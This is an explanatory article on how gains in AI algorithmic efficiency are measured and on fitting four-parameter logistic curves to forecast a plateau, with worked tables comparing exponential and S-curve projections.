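# Logistic curves and plateau forecasts of algorithmic efficiency in AI

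## Algorithmic efficiency and why forecasters fit S-curves to it

In 2012 an image-recognition neural network named AlexNet set off the current wave of interest in deep learning. By 2019 a newer network, EfficientNet, could match AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training computation. Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated this figure in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* by comparing how many arithmetic operations successive published networks needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Chips also improved over those years, but by less. At the original pace of Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, they would have improved 11-fold.

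The factor of 44 is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, the performance a method achieves per unit of computation. Efficiency doubles when a fixed result needs half the computation. The term "algorithmic" covers the design of the network and the way engineers train it, and most recent estimates also include the quality of the training data. For that reason, a post in the Gradient Updates newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls the usual label "probably a bit of a misnomer."

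Forecasters who expect these gains to slow down fit an S-shaped curve to past gains and predict a plateau from its upper end. One measure of the gains is the halving time, which is how long it takes for the computation needed for a fixed result to fall by half. In the AlexNet series it was 16 months, or an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Efficiency seems to have improved faster in language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three often-quoted estimates, which work out to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. A halving time of 7½ months means that efficiency roughly triples every year. Over longer spans, forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The total AlexNet gain was about 1.6 orders of magnitude.

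### Effective compute

Efficiency gains multiply with gains from other sources. A laboratory that buys ten times as many chips and adopts a method that needs a third of the computation can train as if it had thirty times the chips. Forecasters use the term effective compute for physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool from 2023, describes it equivalently as the physical computation that a given level of performance would take if algorithms had never improved.

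For 2012 to 2018, Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold growth in the computation used for the largest training runs by a 25-fold gain in efficiency, which gives a combined increase of 7.5 million-fold. (The efficiency gain reached 44-fold only in 2019.) They described this calculation as the most speculative part of their paper because the 25-fold figure came from a single image task, and they thought that figure was probably too low for the field as a whole.

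A more recent version of the calculation multiplies three factors. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computation per dollar grows 1.5 times a year, investment in hardware 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency 3 times. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten years at that rounded rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, with algorithmic efficiency contributing a factor of about 59,000.

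*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also starts from a yearly tripling of algorithmic efficiency. However, it allows physical training computation to grow only 10,000-fold over the decade, which is slower than the recent 4.5 times a year, and assumes that efficiency growth slows in proportion. Each tenfold increase in physical computation then brings a 5.4-fold gain in efficiency. Four such increases multiply efficiency by 835, which the paper rounds up to 1,000, so effective compute grows ten-million-fold. That is three orders of magnitude below the DeepMind projection, although the two barely differ on the present rate of algorithmic progress.

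### Exponential trends and S-curves

An exponential trend multiplies efficiency by the same factor every year. It forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale and has no built-in limit. An S-curve also accelerates at first, but it rises fastest at its midpoint and then levels off towards a ceiling. The usual choice is the logistic curve, which has four parameters: a baseline, a ceiling, a rate and the date of the midpoint.

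The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for a hypothetical method whose efficiency has tripled every year. It sets today's level at 1 and extends the record with an exponential and two logistic curves, one with a ceiling of 1,000 and the other with a ceiling of 100.

| Years from today | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0041 | 0.0041 | 0.0042 |
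| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 8.9 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 243 | 196 | 71 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 983 | 99.8 |

Over the past data, the three curves differ by at most about one per cent, far too little for any measurement of AI progress to detect. Even two years ahead, a forecaster would struggle to tell them apart. After ten years, the two S-curves differ by a factor of ten, and the exponential is almost 600 times higher than the lower one. A forecaster who had the past data exactly right could therefore still be wrong about the next decade by that factor.

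### Reasons to expect a ceiling, and to doubt that it is near

Even the best method needs some computation to reach a given result, so the efficiency gains available on that result are finite. For some problems, computer scientists know the limit. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economics of AI automation, notes that for a fair share of standard algorithms, running time already grows as slowly with problem size as theory permits. Sorting a list by comparing its items is the textbook example. Hernandez and Brown note that this kind of analysis is impractical for neural network training, because the solutions are approximate and nobody has a clear measure of how hard the problem is. There is therefore good reason to think that training efficiency has a ceiling, but very little evidence of how high it is.

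The other common argument is that researchers take the easy gains first. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples from AI: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Each can happen only once. But harder research doesn't have to mean slower progress if research effort grows too. Moore's law is the standard example. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining it takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s, and for decades the industry supplied them. AI laboratories are also expanding, and Tadepalli reports estimates that their staff has grown about 2.3 to 2.4 times a year since late 2022. Growth levels off when the extra effort no longer keeps up with the extra difficulty, and AI systems that do research could delay that.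 Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grew tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year.

Much of the measured progress may depend on growing computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it estimates, on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations whose benefit increases with the size of the training run, though the estimate rests on a long extrapolation from small experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computation to exploit them, and capabilities stagnate once computation stops growing. If this is roughly right, efficiency could plateau because spending on computation did, even if many good ideas remained to be found.

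One reason to doubt that a plateau is near is that new methods follow old ones. A single method tends to develop slowly, then quickly as its use spreads, and then yield less, but *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that new ways of working can start another period of acceleration. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) shows how this could sustain growth. It proves that the product of several S-curves with staggered midpoints keeps growing exponentially until the last midpoint has passed and plateaus only after that, though its growth rate falls as each component levels off.

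Recent estimates of the pace also look high. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves about 9× a year among models at the frontier of algorithmic quality, with a range from 3× to 40×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds 16× to 60× a year for models released between 2023 and 2025, against about 3× a year in an earlier study of data from 2012 to 2023. The difference is not clean evidence of acceleration, because the newer figure includes post-training (the refinement of a model after its main training run), which the earlier study largely left out, and comes from a line through the most efficient models. Epoch AI warns that such lines often rest on a handful of points and have occasionally given absurd results, such as 30,000× a year. Still, one would expect lower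 estimates if efficiency were already flattening out.

### Three claims about a plateau

People who argue about plateaus often confuse three claims that need quite different evidence: that progress must end somewhere, that the data show it slowing, and that someone can forecast when and at what level it will stop.

For any fixed result, progress will almost certainly end at some point. This conclusion requires no data, but it doesn't tell us when progress will end. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ("sigmoid" is another word for "S-curve") acknowledges that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve, but adds that this "doesn't necessarily happen at the exact moment you're doing your analysis."

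The data are too poor to settle whether progress is slowing now. In the studies that Epoch AI collected, estimates for the main training phase of language models range from 1.1 to 300 times a year once their error bars are included. The post's author gives a best guess of 10 times a year for training as a whole, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and says that the guess might change from one day to the next. Tadepalli pools three estimates for training models with one for running them and gets about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. If the true rate fell from 10 times a year to 3.2, the pace in orders of magnitude per year would halve. That would be a dramatic slowdown, yet both rates are well inside Epoch AI's interval. The same uncertainty weakens any claim that the pace is holding steady or speeding up.

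Forecasting the level and date of a plateau is much harder still, because the data must show not only a bend but also where the curve will level off, and when. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, considered a logistic curve for its own measure of capability in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) but decided against it. The early part of such a curve looks very similar to an exponential, and without any sign of levelling off, METR judged it "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau". Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to turn fast growth into an S-shape at some point, but they also regard the timing and level as "difficult and uncertain". Hernandez and Brown declined to say whether the trend in their series would continue.

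### What forecasters have fitted so far

Searches of preprints and the wider web found no published study that fits a four-parameter logistic directly to a series of algorithmic-efficiency measurements for AI, although people often invoke S-curves in this debate. Such searches can't be exhaustive, and they would miss a fit in a company's internal forecast, but direct fits are at least rare.

Most published fits use a related measure rather than algorithmic efficiency itself. The nearest is a fit to METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model completes half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* reports a mean squared error of about 27 for an S-curve on these data, against about 340 for METR's exponential. A more flexible curve is expected to fit more closely, so the lower error is little evidence about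 future progress. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, places the midpoint of the curve in the past but states that it does not aim to make a rigorous forecast. A time horizon also measures capability rather than efficiency, so it can rise because a laboratory spends more on computation, even if its algorithms are no more efficient.

Other papers fit curves to quantities less directly related to algorithmic efficiency. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve to the share of problems a model solves as training computation increases. The ceiling applies to one training recipe, and the curve doesn't predict when it will be reached. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) models the whole history of AI, with its three rises and two slumps over seventy years, as a sum of several logistic curves.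 *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) studies how the improvement from one benchmark record to the next shrinks over time. Because its data series are so short, the paper leaves open which of two mathematical forms better describes the shrinking, and the two forms give different forecasts.

Long-range models of AI development include a plateau in efficiency itself, usually as an assumption. Epoch AI polled its staff to set the default range for the maximum possible gain in its tool. *GATE* lets users set the maximum according to their own beliefs.

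## How algorithmic efficiency is measured over time

Fitting a curve requires a series of dated efficiency values. Researchers have produced these in four ways: retraining old and new networks to the same target, fitting a formula that includes time, putting many benchmarks on one scale, and finding the smallest training run that reaches a given level of capability. Estimated efficiency gains range from less than 2 times to 60 times a year, and much of that spread comes from the methods rather than from AI itself.

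### Retraining networks to a fixed target

The most direct way to measure algorithmic efficiency over time is the one Hernandez and Brown used to compare AlexNet and EfficientNet. Their target was AlexNet's accuracy. A network had to include the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They retrained 15 networks from public code, and EfficientNet's developers supplied the figures for a sixteenth.

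The computation is the number of operations per image, times the number of images, times the number of passes through the images before the network reaches the target. Every network learned from the same 1.28 million images, so that number cancels out. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image, or 69.3 billion operations per image in total. EfficientNet needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion, or 1.56 billion in total, and the ratio of the two totals is the factor of 44.

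| Network | Year | Passes | Billion operations per image | Efficiency (AlexNet = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44 |

The series consists of these six networks because only they set efficiency records. One of the other ten, VGG-11, needed 38% more computation than AlexNet, even though it was newer and its final accuracy was higher.

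Measured efficiency depends on how the networks are trained. Networks learn in steps that shrink as training proceeds. The usual schedule cut the step size tenfold after 30 passes, and many networks reached the target at exactly pass 31. When Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, measured efficiency often rose by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. If AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 of its 90 passes, when it had reached 78.8% accuracy, the overall gain would have been 30-fold, and the halving time would have lengthened only from 16 months to about 18.

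The choice of target can matter much more. Hernandez and Brown found a similar halving time, 17 months, for a more demanding level of image recognition, but only 6 months for machine translation. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) used a statistical model to estimate the halving time for a range of ImageNet targets. The estimate was 7.7 months for 60% accuracy on a network's single best guess, and under 3 weeks for 88%. An old network can reach an easy target with a little more computation, but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one. Retraining also can't measure progress made before the first network reached the target. Hernandez and Brown thought AlexNet itself was a large advance in efficiency, but their series starts with AlexNet and so leaves that advance out.

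### Scaling laws with a time term

Retraining models is laborious, and too expensive for today's largest ones. Researchers can instead collect published results and use statistics to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more computation. A scaling law is a formula for how performance improves as a model gets more computation or data. Adding a term for the calendar year estimates how much performance improved for other reasons. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that growth in inputs does not explain. Any error in how the formula accounts for computation therefore carries over into the estimate of algorithmic progress.

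Erdil and Besiroglu did this for more than a hundred image-recognition models. The central part of their formula is:

log of effective compute = constant + a × (year − 2012) + c × log of physical computation

Here *a* is what a year of better algorithms contributes, and *c* is what additional computation contributes. Better algorithms match the effect of doubling the computation after (c ÷ a) × ln 2 years. The estimates of 0.159 for *a* and 0.154 for *c* give about 8 months. Repeating the fit on resampled versions of the data gave an average of 9 months and a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 months.

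Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why this estimate is so much shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which makes progress look slow, and retraining old networks with modern software leaves out any gains from that software.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the approach to text. They gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and found the necessary details for 231 of them, from 2012 to 2023. Performance here is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word (or part of a word) in a test text. They started from a well-known scaling law:

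L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and D is the amount of training text. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year, so a newer model behaves as if it were larger and trained on more text. The computation for a training run is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rate of efficiency is the sum of the two factors' growth rates.

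Ho and colleagues estimated a halving time of 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which corresponds to a 2.7-fold gain per year (1.8 to 6.3). They tried about 90 versions of the formula, and the ten best gave a similar central estimate of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6. Some versions in which the exponents changed over time predicted the data almost as well, so the data don't establish which form progress took. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, but the dataset contains no directly observed gain of even 10,000-fold.

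Whitfill (2025) raises a more serious problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The formula treats all laboratories as having the same algorithms in any given year, but some have better ones and take this into account when choosing the size of their training runs. If the laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes gains from the algorithms to the data, and the estimate of progress is too low. If they use less data because their algorithms are better, the estimate is too high.

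Whitfill suspects the second case. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put the data exponent β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. The rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, so a β nine times too small makes the logarithmic rate nine times too high. Correcting for this in full would reduce a yearly tripling to growth of about 13% a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and accepts that the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their dataset. The full correction is probably too extreme to take literally, but in Whitfill's simulations even moderate selection made true progress of 45% a year appear as 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the selection.

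### Many benchmarks on one scale

A scaling-law estimate needs a test that remains informative for many years, and most benchmarks don't last that long. Early models score close to zero, and within a year or two the best models score close to the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* addresses this by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score is 50% when the two are equal, and it follows an S-curve as capability rises above or falls below difficulty. Models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if enough other models link their benchmarks.

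This produces a series for capability, and a further step converts it into efficiency. The paper assumes that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation:

C = k × log F + b

The paper models capability as C = k ln(F) + b, where F is training computation, k is the benefit of more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in computation but share a training recipe. The paper identifies only three suitable families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. Their average slope is 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives an efficiency gain of about 6 times a year. The same calculation gives 9 times a year for the models with the highest b of their time instead of the highest capability.

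The result depends heavily on twelve models from one company. The estimated gain is 4-fold a year using the slope from LLaMA 2 alone and 20-fold using the slope from LLaMA 3.1. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. The paper treats the LLaMA 3.1 figure as less reliable but gives no clear reason to exclude it. It also assumes that k stays constant as methods improve, an assumption that fails if better methods help large training runs more than small ones.

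### The smallest training run to reach a level

MIRI's estimate combines Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of widely used benchmarks. It doesn't require a scaling law. For each of several score levels, the estimate's author kept only the models that had reached that level with less computation than any earlier model, then fitted a line to them. The slope of the line is the yearly efficiency gain at that level.

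The slopes ranged from about 2 times a year to an absurd 30,000 times. The 16 in MIRI's estimate is the median slope, and the 60 is an average that the author weighted by his judgement. He treated both numbers with caution, and his overall expectation for the coming year was 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

This method measures catch-up, or how quickly later developers can match an existing capability with less computation. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers know that the capability is achievable and can train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model's total does not include the computation used for the large model.

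Critics objected that a few inefficient models drive the result. Developers of some models, such as xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, are widely thought to have used extra computation to make up for weaker algorithms. When such a model is the first to reach a level, the line starts too high and falls steeply as soon as an ordinary competitor arrives. Grok 3 was the first to reach one of the levels, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less estimated computation, a drop too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress. In a similar example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release with roughly a fifth of the training computation, a rate that would compound to a 244-million-fold gain over a year.

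The objection is only partly right. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowers the weighted average from about 60 to 44 but leaves the median at 16, so these two models don't explain why the estimate is so much higher than earlier ones. The wide spread between levels is still a good reason to distrust any exact figure.

Errors in the computation estimates are probably a bigger problem, because they don't cancel out. A model whose computation is underestimated looks like a record and enters the series, while one whose computation is overestimated usually drops out. Because of a couple of such errors, an early version of the analysis showed a roughly 200-fold efficiency gain per year.

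### Why the annual rates differ

The table converts all of these results to yearly gains. Some describe a past period, and others are judgements about the current pace.

| Source | Type of estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | History, 2012–2019 | Image networks, fixed target | 1.7× | none given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | History, from 2012 | Image networks | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
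| Ho and colleagues | History, 2012–2023 | Language models, before post-training | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Recent history | Most capable language models | 6× | 1–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Recent history | Most efficient language models | 9× | 3–40× |
| MIRI | Recent history, 2023–2025 | Catch-up, with post-training | 16–60× | see text |
| Epoch AI | Current pace, judgement | All training of language models | 10× | 2–50× |
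| Tadepalli | Current pace, pooled | Training and running models | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

Even the ranges are uncertain. Epoch AI's recalculation with updated data widened the interval for Ho and colleagues' estimate to a factor of between 1.5 and 64 per year.

Reports that summarize these estimates can give very different ranges, depending on which studies they cite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year and cites a single study from 2024. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60 times because it also draws on newer estimates from Epoch AI and MIRI. Forecasts can depend heavily on which range is used. Tadepalli simulated whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration with no additional chips or staff. This happened in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency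 growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Part of the difference comes from what the estimates hold fixed. Hernandez and Brown measured how little compute a 2019 network needed for a 2012 task. MIRI's line keeps adding higher levels of performance, and Erdil and Besiroglu's results suggest that compute requirements fall faster for demanding targets. A study that follows the frontier will therefore tend to find faster progress than one that stays with an old target, even if both describe the same research.

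Post-training accounts for another part of the gain, though only the newer estimates include it. Epoch AI puts the gain from the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, at roughly 10-fold on some benchmarks. But these models also use more computation each time they answer. Estimates that count only training computation leave this out, so some of the gain they measure comes from shifting computation from training to use.

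Data quality is harder to separate. All of Hernandez and Brown's networks learned from the same images, so better data could not have contributed to their factor of 44. For language models, Ho and colleagues say they can't distinguish better data from better use of data. Epoch AI suspects that data makes up a large part of recent gains. Its post points out that at 10 times a year, efficiency would have improved about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, though their designs aren't very different. Distillation can produce large savings of this kind. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to exclude distilled models for this reason, whereas MIRI includes them.

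Because of these differences, the estimates conflict less than they seem to. Suppose that efficiency before post-training triples every year, and that reasoning methods add a single 10-fold gain within a two-year period. Efficiency then grows 90-fold over the two years, or about 9.5-fold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's guess. A figure near 3 and a figure near 10 can therefore both describe the same period correctly. The example doesn't prove that the guess is right or show how much of the faster rate will last.

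### Effects on a fitted curve

Someone who wants to test for a plateau can't simply take any of these series and fit a logistic curve to it.

Estimates from scaling laws are the least suitable for detecting a slowdown. Both formulas assume that efficiency grows by the same factor every year, so they produce an exponential trend regardless of what happened. If efficiency had quadrupled every year for five years and then doubled every year for another five, a straight-line fit on a logarithmic scale to evenly spaced data would give a constant 2.8 times a year. This would miss the slowdown and overstate the current pace by about 40%. Erdil and Besiroglu chose a constant rate because they had too few models to estimate each year separately, and they warn against concluding that the pace was constant. Ho and colleagues checked for a single change of pace by comparing the periods before and after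 various years. Progress looked faster after every cut-off, but only the one at the start of 2017 made a pronounced difference. They describe the test as under-powered, so it could easily have missed a moderate slowdown.

Retraining doesn't require this assumption, so Hernandez and Brown's series could show a bend. But the series has only six points, so the choice of a single point can create one. Two of their record-setting networks date from 2017. If ShuffleNet v1 represents that year, the yearly gain falls from 2.1 times (2012–2014) to 1.7 (2014–2017) and then 1.4 (2017–2019), which looks like the start of a plateau. If MobileNet v1 is used instead, the gain falls from 2.1 to 1.4 and then rises to 2.0. Speedrun records, in which people compete to train the same small model as quickly as possible, provide many more points for a single target.

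A fixed target can also leave little room for further improvement. EfficientNet needed only 4 passes through the images to match AlexNet, so cutting passes further would gain little, although a network could in principle learn from fewer images. Hernandez and Brown suggested that a gain of only 2-fold in five years would be a clear sign that algorithmic progress had slowed. On an old target, it might only mean that the task now took little compute and researchers had moved on to harder ones. A ceiling fitted to this series would apply to matching AlexNet's 2012 performance at recognising images, and would be of very little use for predicting progress in language models.

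Joined benchmarks avoid this problem, but the height of the resulting curve depends on the slope k. For models with the same training computation, the same rise in capability counts as a 1,000-fold efficiency gain with LLaMA 2's slope and a 100,000-fold gain with LLaMA 3.1's. A ceiling fitted to such a series would also shift by a factor of 100, and the fit's error bars would not include this uncertainty because they treat k as known.

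Noisy data can also easily appear to bend when the underlying trend has not changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a procedure for detecting sudden accelerations in capability. On simulated data with no acceleration, the procedure reported one 38% of the time on average. On the real data, it found that the pace nearly doubled around April 2024, just below the paper's threshold for an acceleration. A search for slowdowns in similar data would also need to be tested on simulated data with no slowdown.

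Splicing several short series into a long one can create a false appearance of acceleration. If a forecaster used Hernandez and Brown's series up to 2019, Ho and colleagues' rate up to 2023 and MIRI's median for the next two years, the combined series would rise about 600,000-fold, and its yearly gain would jump from 1.7-fold to 2.7-fold and then to 16-fold. These jumps would not be evidence of acceleration. Hernandez and Brown's period lies entirely within the one that Ho and colleagues studied, and the two estimates already differ there, so the jump in 2019 comes from switching between measures. Splicing can also create a false plateau. If a series that includes post-training grows 9-fold a year and the next one, which leaves it out, grows 2.7-fold, the combined curve bends sharply where they join, and a logistic fit would put the inflection point near that date.

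## The logistic curve and its four parameters

A forecaster who has a usable series still has to choose a formula for the curve. The four-parameter logistic is:

E(t) = B + (A − B) / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

E(t) is efficiency at date t, B is the baseline, A is the ceiling, k is the rate and t0 is the date of the inflection point. These letters are unrelated to those in the scaling laws above. Long before t0, the exponential term is very large, so the fraction is close to zero and the curve stays near B. At t0, the term equals 1, which puts the curve halfway between B and A. Long after t0, the term is close to zero, and the curve approaches A without reaching it.

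### What each parameter changes

Changing t0 alone shifts the whole curve left or right without changing its shape. If t0 moves two years later, the curve reaches every level two years later. *The use of Gompertz models in growth analyses, and new Gompertz-model approach* (Tjørve and Tjørve, 2017), a review of growth curves in biology, calls such a parameter a location parameter, as opposed to the shape parameters that bend or stretch a curve.

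Changing k alone tilts the curve around its midpoint. A higher k makes the curve lower before t0 and higher after it. The curve takes about 4.4 ÷ k years to climb from 10% to 90% of the way up, or four years when k is 1.1 and eight years when k is 0.55. It is steepest at t0, where its slope is k(A − B)/4.

Raising A alone stretches the curve upwards from the baseline. The date of the midpoint doesn't change, but the height of every point above the baseline, including the earliest, grows in the same proportion. With a baseline of zero, doubling the ceiling doubles the whole curve. To double the ceiling and still match the early data, a forecaster also has to move t0 later, by about seven and a half months if k is 1.1.

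Raising B alone lifts the lower end and leaves the ceiling where it was, which compresses the curve into a narrower range.

Papers use these letters in different ways. In a four-parameter curve from microbiology that Tjørve and Tjørve describe, A is the rise above the baseline B, so the ceiling is A + B. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, B is the steepness, and the horizontal axis is the logarithm of computation instead of the date. Readers therefore need a paper's formula to interpret its parameter values.

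### The growth law

The formula gives the level of efficiency at each date. The same curve also follows a simple rule for how fast efficiency grows, which is easiest to see when the baseline is zero. The formula is then E = A / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0))), and its slope is:

dE/dt = k × E × exp(−k(t − t0)) / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

E/A equals 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0))), so the long fraction on the right is just 1 − E/A. Dividing both sides by E gives the proportional growth rate, which is growth as a share of the current level:

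(dE/dt) / E = k(1 − E/A)

While efficiency E is a tiny fraction of the ceiling A, the bracket is almost 1 and efficiency grows exponentially at rate k. The relative growth rate then falls linearly as E rises, reaching k/2 at the inflection point, where E is half of A.

Suppose B is 0, A is 1,000, k is 1.1 per year and t0 is 2030. Efficiency triples every year at first, because exp(1.1) is about 3. The last column of the table shows how many times efficiency would multiply in a full year at each date's growth rate.

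| Year | Efficiency | Units added per year | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.00 |
| 2026 | 12 | 13 | 2.96 |
| 2028 | 100 | 99 | 2.69 |
| 2030 | 500 | 275 | 1.73 |
| 2032 | 900 | 99 | 1.12 |
| 2034 | 988 | 13 | 1.01 |

The number of units added per year rises until 2030, then falls symmetrically. The yearly multiple falls from the beginning, though at first too slowly to measure. By 2028 efficiency is already a tenth of its ceiling, and its proportional growth rate is still 90% of what it was at the start.

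The bracket has a physical reason in a population of animals or cells, where each member has less room or food as the population fills its environment. Algorithms have no obvious equivalent, and nothing about neural networks implies that the growth rate falls by exactly 10% when efficiency reaches 10% of its limit.

### Efficiency itself or its logarithm

A forecaster can fit the logistic curve to the efficiency multiplier, as in the example above, or to its logarithm, and the two fits describe different kinds of slowdown.

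On the usual logarithmic graph, a logistic in the multiplier with a baseline of zero is a straight line that bends over near the top, not an S. In the example, efficiency reaches 500 at the inflection point, which is already 2.7 of the 3 orders of magnitude between 1 and the ceiling. Efficiency grows at close to its maximum exponential rate until it is within a factor of ten of the ceiling, then levels off within a few years.

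A logistic in the logarithm is S-shaped on that graph. Its formula is:

log₁₀ E(t) = b + (a − b) / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here b and a are the baseline and ceiling in orders of magnitude. Progress starts slowly, speeds up to a peak of k(a − b)/4 orders of magnitude per year at the halfway point, then gradually slows. In the multiplier version k was the initial growth rate, but here it determines how quickly growth builds up and fades. For a curve that spans three orders of magnitude and peaks at a tripling per year (0.48 orders of magnitude), k is 0.64, whereas an initial tripling per year in the multiplier version gives a k of 1.1.

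To see how far the two forecasts can diverge, suppose efficiency has risen from a baseline of 1 to 100 and is now tripling every year, and a forecaster believes today is the inflection point.

| Years from today | Logistic in the multiplier | Logistic in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| −2 | 3.3 | 13 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 197 | 770 |
| 5 | 199 | 4,600 |
| 10 | 199 | 9,300 |
| Ceiling | 199 | 10,000 |

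In the multiplier column, "halfway" means half of the units, so the curve allows roughly one more doubling. In the logarithmic column it means half of the orders of magnitude, which allows another hundredfold gain. The ceilings therefore differ by a factor of 50, even though both curves have the same current level, current growth and inflection date.

The two curves also imply different past growth rates. Over the past two years, efficiency would have grown by a factor of about 5.5 a year on the multiplier version and 2.8 on the logarithmic one, so good data from those years could distinguish them. More generally, a logistic in the multiplier with a zero baseline can't be right if the yearly multiple rose for several years before it fell, because on that curve the yearly multiple always falls. Existing AI data are a weak basis for this test, since a switch between measures can look like an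 acceleration.

The scale also determines which data points most affect the fit. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* fits a logistic with no baseline to METR's time horizons in raw units, whereas METR fitted a straight line to their logarithms. The paper notes that the two fits are not directly comparable because they minimise different kinds of error. In raw units, missing a 100-minute horizon by 10% adds 10,000 times as much squared error as missing a 1-minute horizon by 10%, so the latest few models largely determine the raw fit. Its inflection point, in June 2025, is when the number of minutes added per year peaked. By the growth law, the proportional growth rate would already have halved from its early value by then, which is a much stronger claim than that a slowdown was about to begin.

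Biologists use both scales, depending on what they measure. *PMAnalyzer*, a tool for analysing bacterial growth, fits a logistic to raw readings of how much light a culture absorbs. *The Development of Machine Learning-Assisted Software for Predicting the Interaction Behaviours* gives a logistic for the logarithm of the number of bacteria. Its formula replaces k with the peak growth rate, k(a − b)/4, which is easier to compare between experiments.

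For algorithmic efficiency, the logarithm is usually a better choice than the multiplier itself. Gains multiply, measurement errors are more often percentages than fixed amounts, and halving the computation is the same kind of advance at an efficiency of 10 as at 1,000. Using the multiplier would be reasonable if there were grounds to expect rapid progress right up to a hard limit.

### When to estimate the baseline

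A forecaster can estimate the baseline from data that include a flat stretch before growth accelerates. Data from bacterial cultures often include such a stretch because the cells need time to adapt before they multiply. *PMAnalyzer* estimates the starting level separately for each culture.

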